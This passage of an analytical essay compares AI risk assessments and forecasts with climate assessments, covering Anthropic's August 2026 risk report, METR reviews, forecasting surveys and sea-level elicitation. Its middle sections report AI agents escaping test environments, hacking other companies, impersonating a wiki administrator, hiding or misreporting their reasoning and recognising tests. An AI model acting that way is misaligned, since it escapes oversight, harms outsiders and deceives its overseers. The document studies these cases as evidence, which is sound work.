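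Demands for firm evidence could also favour understatement. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that the evidence on AI is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened. Governments that wait for strong evidence may therefore neglect new dangers. The three compared calls for more proof to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and wanted governments to start with rules that would produce evidence.

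American politicians also cited the need for research as a reason to delay action on acid rain. But they funded that research, and critics of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) could compare its summary with published studies. By contrast, AI companies hold much of the evidence on AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, without recommending particular policies.

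The 2026 edition described rapid progress in mathematics, coding and independent work, and continued failures at some simple tasks. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers might release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries, and its authors do not have to agree on one answer. In the first edition, in 2025, they agreed that current AI was not capable enough to escape human control, but reported that experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. An agreed statement that a loss of control "cannot be excluded" would have hidden this disagreement. However, the report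 did not give the number of experts who held each view.

The choice of chair could favour drama, since Bengio is among the best-known people warning about AI. Delay has the opposite effect when the news is getting worse, because the report misses the latest events. In May 2026, three months after the second edition appeared, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began breaking out of their test environments at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The authors had published two short updates between the first and second editions to keep up with events. IPCC authors also work with evidence that is a year or more old, but the climate changes less in a year than AI does.

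### Selling power and promising safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Investors pay for capability and regulators worry about danger, so a company can gain by exaggerating what its models can do and understating how dangerous they are.

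A company might announce that its next model will do a year's research in a week, and that there is almost no chance of losing control of it. The first claim attracts investors and the second reassures regulators, but they are in tension because a model that capable would probably be harder to control. The company can make both claims without anyone lying, if the sales team selects the most impressive results and the safety team selects the most comforting tests. Climate scientists have less room to do this, because a higher projection of warming makes their subject look both more important and more dangerous.

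Some critics suspect that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is most plausible when a warning concerns AI in general. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "the risks are clearly here", he makes his industry sound important without giving customers a reason to avoid Claude. If such warnings are mainly advertising, we would expect executives to warn dramatically about the future of AI but only mildly about the products they sell today.

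Anthropic's conduct partly fits that prediction. After Claude models had hacked outsiders during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the letter among the complaints of the critic Nathan Calvin and reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but cited safety measures that had cost it money, such as delaying a model called Mythos, adding strong safeguards against biological weapons and supporting a California safety law. These measures are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, which costs a company almost nothing to write.

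In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first have its most powerful abilities in that area. A company that makes such an announcement is warning the public about a current product and also boasting about how capable it is.

The advertising theory also can't explain warnings from people who want the companies to stop. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Soares's warnings don't help sell Claude either, though he does have a book to promote.

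Journalists add their own drama. On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but the article's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release". About five hours later, Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

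The press can exaggerate an AI incident even when the company involved has kept quiet about it. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as a person and makes good clickbait. He also describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share solutions to their tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

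### Anthropic's report of August 2026

In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its own models. Outsiders from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, saw a fuller version, which makes the report an unusually good test of whether companies understate danger.

One subject of the report was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could outpace efforts to make AI safe. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

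The fuller report that METR read was less definite. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

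The public sentence was probably accurate by Anthropic's own estimate, but it was a poor description of what Anthropic knew because it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may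 imminently meet" its threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic did not round 1.97 up, as a company that only wanted to impress investors would have. Scientific restraint would explain this, but so would self-interest, since crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. Honest error may also have played a part. METR's team had no product to protect, and according to Mowshowitz it had not expected much acceleration. In the financial press, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) treated the August report as a warning.

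The report's other main subject was misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), so it was willing to publish some unwelcome news. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. That reason will not last as models become more capable, and the reviewers called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

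Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have escaped the company's notice. Its contents page lists four supporting arguments, two for "unlikely" and two for only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the odds of hidden misalignment start at even and each argument halves them, four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. But if all four assume that the model can't distinguish tests from real use, and it can, the probability could still be close to 50%.

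Anthropic acknowledged four limitations: models may recognise tests more often than it believed, they might have stronger hidden abilities than it thought, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. All four would make the danger greater. An unbiased estimate should already allow for such possibilities, but a word like "low" does not show whether Anthropic's did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credited the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, but complained that it conceded objections without changing its conclusions.

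METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most details about AI and its risks come from the companies, which is partly why these reviews are valuable. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of one Claude model in September, Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. The company could also have vetoed the misalignment review, but it removed nothing from it. However, it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration of research, saying the details could help other developers.

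METR could still publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic did not suppress the bad news, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning as they can check an IPCC chapter against the papers it cites. The terms later improved. According to the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access* (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors since 15 October, and the company cannot veto what they publish about risk.

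### What insiders and other researchers fear

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills for her November article that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

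Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of employees feel this way, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But other evidence points in the same direction. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source on "real concern" among researchers, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI research. According to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter but no chief executive did.

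Scientific reticence therefore poorly describes AI companies' staff in 2026. Hansen struggled to name one glaciologist who would speak publicly, whereas worried AI researchers sign letters and resign. But Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that the subject "hardly registers" in the White House and Congress.

Most AI researchers do not work for these companies. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that few named extinction as their chief concern. The rest may still have thought it possible. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation might well name misinformation first.

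Insiders at AI companies may be more frightened than other researchers because they have seen unreleased models. But these companies may also attract people who already believe that AI will become extremely powerful. A fairer comparison would be to show the unreleased models to a random sample of outside researchers and ask their opinions before and after.

### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists have a well-tested theory of why greenhouse gases warm the planet. Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in assumed emissions from errors in physics because this theory connects forcing to temperature. No comparable theory connects how a company trains an AI model to the chance that people will lose control of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this danger "nascent" and says it has no settled methods for assessing whether AI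 systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on tests of their behaviour only because training taught them how to pass.

Bias is harder to detect in assessments of AI risk than in climate projections. Satellite measurements eventually showed that the IPCC's 2001 report had projected too little sea level rise. But if Anthropic calls a risk low and no catastrophe follows, the company may have been right or lucky. METR could show that the public statement about research speed was milder than the private evidence, because both concerned something measurable, but it had to rely on judgment to assess the argument about misalignment.

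Leading experts also disagree openly about what to expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

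The view of Kapoor and his colleagues is compatible with METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates from that estimate that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Kapoor and his colleagues disagree with her about how much everything else will change as progress on checkable tasks speeds up; they are not concealing a similar fear.

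Brysse and colleagues' hypothesis was about a field with a broad consensus, and pressure could shift that consensus as a whole. Experts on AI risk have no such consensus, so the same pressures may divide them into camps instead. A researcher who finds talk of extinction embarrassing can easily find respected colleagues who agree, and one who thinks her employer is too complacent can resign and say so, as Coxon did.

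## Have AI experts' forecasts been too low or too high?

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Researchers can check forecasts of test scores or company revenue much as they check old temperature projections, because those forecasts include a number and a date. Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did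 forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organisers published the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
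| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low percentage doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. If a score could fall into any of four equally likely ranges, even a perfect forecaster would give only 25% to the range that came up. AI did better than the groups expected all four times, which is stronger evidence that they underestimated it. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

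Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts may just expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

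Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The questions favoured these assumptions because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

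### Forecasts for 2025

The errors were smaller among people who looked only a year ahead and already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

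| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
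| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was so accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

The cybersecurity forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on such a test might also be good at real attacks. The companies reported them anyway. Companies have motives to understate danger, but allowing for those motives made these forecasts less accurate.

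The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the right one, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for the five tests, which is close to 80%, but only 58% did for revenue.

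A few of the questions came closer to measuring danger by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance of an increase in the rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance of an increase in the rating for models acting on their own, and both happened. These ratings are OpenAI's judgements of what its models could help people do, and they don't measure how much harm has occurred.

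### A panel that keeps revising

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Several of its early forecasts proved too low within months. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, which makes the score less impressive.

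The forecasts for mathematics were more clearly too low. In 2025 fewer than a quarter of the experts thought AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026, as Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard problems. AI solved one in September 2026, which Todd says almost nobody predicted, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported in November settled another. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054.

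Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, so his article supports his earlier position. But he also lists his own misses, including the 7% chance he had given AI of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

The panel has since raised its expectations. In April and May 2026 it again answered a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Under the revision test, one upward revision in nine months is weak evidence that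 the earlier answers were biased.

The same survey also covered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, but their median date is now slightly earlier, at 2047.

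Even the revised forecasts may be too low. The median expert in the survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

One of the panel's best-known findings was misreported. The institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her answer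 should be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

The blogger titotal reported in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a superforecaster on the panel had admitted misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute had worded it that way so that it could score the answers, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The institute corrected its report, and its *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% as a share of the panel. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress as a whole, and nobody can now tell how the respondents understood it.

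### Forecasts that came too early

Predictions of when AI would replace workers or spread through the economy have more often been too early than too late. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars of all makes provided 0.27% of American rideshare trips. LEAP's median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, which would require the share to double every year for six years.

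In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Hinton's advice assumed that a machine that read scans better would make radiologists unnecessary, which does not follow if they also do other work.

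It is too early to judge the main forecasts of job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That August, Musk agreed with a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026, and the median expert on LEAP's panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend. There may be an early sign of trouble for beginners. The share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who had up to a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% by late 2025. Some of the panel blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

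AI Forecast Ledger found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, the one about the gold medal in mathematics. The misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Both can be right, because the website collects the "loudest" public predictions, many of them by executives, while Todd mostly scored surveys. He agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but thinks they were only slightly so. In his view, anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

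### From progress to danger

In May and June 2026 LEAP asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall answers and the median forecast of four leading AI models, which answered a similar question in September:

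| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Other surveys have produced much higher figures by using a looser definition of catastrophe. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030. A $100 billion loss is a far lower bar than the death of 800 million people. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025.

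A forecast of catastrophe combines a judgement about how capable AI will become with one about how dangerous it would then be, much as a warming projection combines emissions with the climate's response. The scores from 2022 onwards test only the judgement about capability. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's figures for 2100, a 10% risk if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely, her estimate of the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If she learns that she underestimated progress and reverses those odds, her estimate rises to 8%. But if the risk under rapid progress is really 3%, the correct figure is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 2% = 2.75%, so her original 4% was too high even though she underestimated progress.

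This has happened with smaller harms. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then assistants. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and thought AI would shift people's political views, but has since said he was mostly wrong about both. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters have a much better record on technology than on politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI affects the world. The survey respondents who doubted that AI could help untrained people make weapons made the opposite mistake and underestimated the danger.

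Faster progress also raises the expected benefits. In LEAP's June and July 2026 survey, the median expert forecast an American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Some of the benefits could reduce other dangers, such as disease.

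Accuracy on short-term forecasts does not seem to be related to views of the long-term danger. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of several long-term risks. The accuracy measure covered subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so this is only a rough test of whether people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about it. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast results on the AI tests about as accurately as those who expected such machines later.

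Waiting will not settle the question quickly either. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. If someone considers the two groups equally credible today and the century ends without a catastrophe, her confidence in the sceptics should rise only from 50% to about 56%, because the worried group also gave that outcome an 80% chance.

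Forecasts of smaller disasters could be checked sooner. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. These events would test how well forecasters judge accidents and cyberattacks. They would be weaker evidence about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity, since a failed power grid and a loss of control over superhuman machines have different causes.

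## Should readers adjust an assessment for a suspected lean?

A reader who finds that past assessments were too low has a reason to raise the next estimate, but usually by less than the average past error, because part of that error was probably luck.

Imagine that she compares eight old estimates with what happened. The outcomes exceeded the estimates by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the squared standard error of that average is 2² ÷ 8 = 0.5. Before she looked, she thought a lean in either direction equally likely and probably small. In statistical terms, her prior for the bias was centred on zero with a variance of 1. The best correction is the average error multiplied by the prior variance and divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error:

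1 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

If a unit is 10 centimetres of sea level, the reader should adjust a projection of 60 centimetres to about 67. Someone more sceptical that there is a bias, with a prior variance of 0.25, would add only a third of a unit. Even the best correction helps only on average, because single outcomes vary so much that adding two thirds of a unit will take the reader further from the truth about 44% of the time.

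The calculation assumes that the eight errors are independent, but errors often share a cause. For example, the same advances in language models led to all four AI results that forecasters underestimated in 2022. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the squared standard error grows to 0.5 × (1 + 7*r*). When *r* is 0.5, it is 2.25, and the correction shrinks to 1 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.3 units. If all eight errors had exactly the same cause (*r* = 1), the correction would be 0.2 units.

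If someone chose the eight cases because they were surprising, the true average error could be zero. The revision test is less prone to this problem if it is applied to every estimate a panel has published.

### When the estimate is very small

A tiny probability may need a much larger correction, even if nobody was biased. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

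P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate of the risk is about a thousand times the report's.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable, but one safety argument for the Brookhaven particle collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about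 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

That argument did contain a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the size of any adjustment depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is. If it were one in a billion rather than one in a thousand, the adjustment would disappear.

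A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of error. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments this way, each meant to hold if the previous one failed.

Doubt about an assessment doesn't by itself justify raising an ordinary estimate. Doubt about a risk put at one in a billion pushes the estimate up, because nearly any other value would be higher. Doubt about an estimate of 30% could push it either way, and doubt about a claim that disaster is 99.9% certain should push it down.

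### When a correction makes things worse

Past underestimates of one quantity may be no evidence that estimates of another are too low. Suppose four of the eight old estimates were of ice and were 2 units too low on average, while the other four were of temperature and were right on average. Adding two thirds of a unit to every estimate would leave the ice estimates 1⅓ units too low on average and make the temperature estimates too high. Likewise, underestimates of AI test scores are little evidence that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too low.

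An assessment may also already include the correction. According to RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, the IPCC raised its sea level projections for 2100 again in its Sixth Assessment and warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres with very high emissions. Someone who adds 20 centimetres to the new figures because the 2007 report left out faster ice flow is correcting for the same omission twice. Others may then add their own margins. If a national agency, a city and an engineer each in turn raise a sound estimate by 20% without telling one another, the result is 73% too high.

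Moving the whole estimate is also a mistake if the authors neglected only the tail. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct the tail alone. It starts with four projections from the Sixth Assessment: two from standard ice sheet models, one from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and one from expert judgement. It keeps the standard models' figures for the middle two thirds of the distribution. Further out, it gives growing weight to whichever of the four projections is most extreme.

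With very high emissions, the median sea-level rise by 2100 stayed at 0.8 metres, but the 95th percentile was 1.9 metres. Adding 20 centimetres to the IPCC's "likely" range of 0.6–1.0 metres would overstate the median and still not show how likely a rise of 1.9 metres is.

The result depends on how much one trusts the standard models. The four projections put the chance of more than 1 metre of sea-level rise at 2% to 51%, and Grandey and colleagues arrived at 16%. Taking the most extreme projection also guarantees a wide tail, whether or not that projection is reliable.

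### Asking the experts one by one

The expert judgement in that mix came from an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining individual probability judgements. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. In early 2018, 22 ice sheet experts attended two-day meetings, 13 in Washington and nine near London. They discussed the questions to clear up misunderstandings, then answered them privately.

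For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, each expert estimated how snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea would affect sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They gave a median and 5th and 95th percentiles for each estimate. The organisers fixed the warming at either 2°C or 5°C by 2100 so that opinions about emissions or climate sensitivity would not affect the answers.

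The experts also took a test of 16 questions about their field, with answers the organisers could check. If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 14 of the 16 true values should fall between her 5th and 95th percentiles. The organisers scored each expert on this accuracy and on how narrow the ranges were, and gave higher scorers more weight. Experts below a minimum accuracy got no weight, so the final figures came from eight people.

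| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Elicitation, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |
| IPCC's Fifth Assessment, very high emissions | 19 cm | 6–35 cm | Not given |

The last two rows assume roughly similar warming. Including seawater expansion and other sources, the median total sea level rise for 5°C of warming was 1.11 metres, with a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres.

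The organisers also asked whether extremes would occur together. The chance that all three ice sheets would exceed their own 95th percentiles would be 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) if they behaved independently and 1 in 20 if they always moved together. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), two of whom worked on the elicitation, explain in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* that the usual statistical model treats the far extremes as unrelated, which can understate the probability of very high sea levels. Allowing for links between the extremes raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

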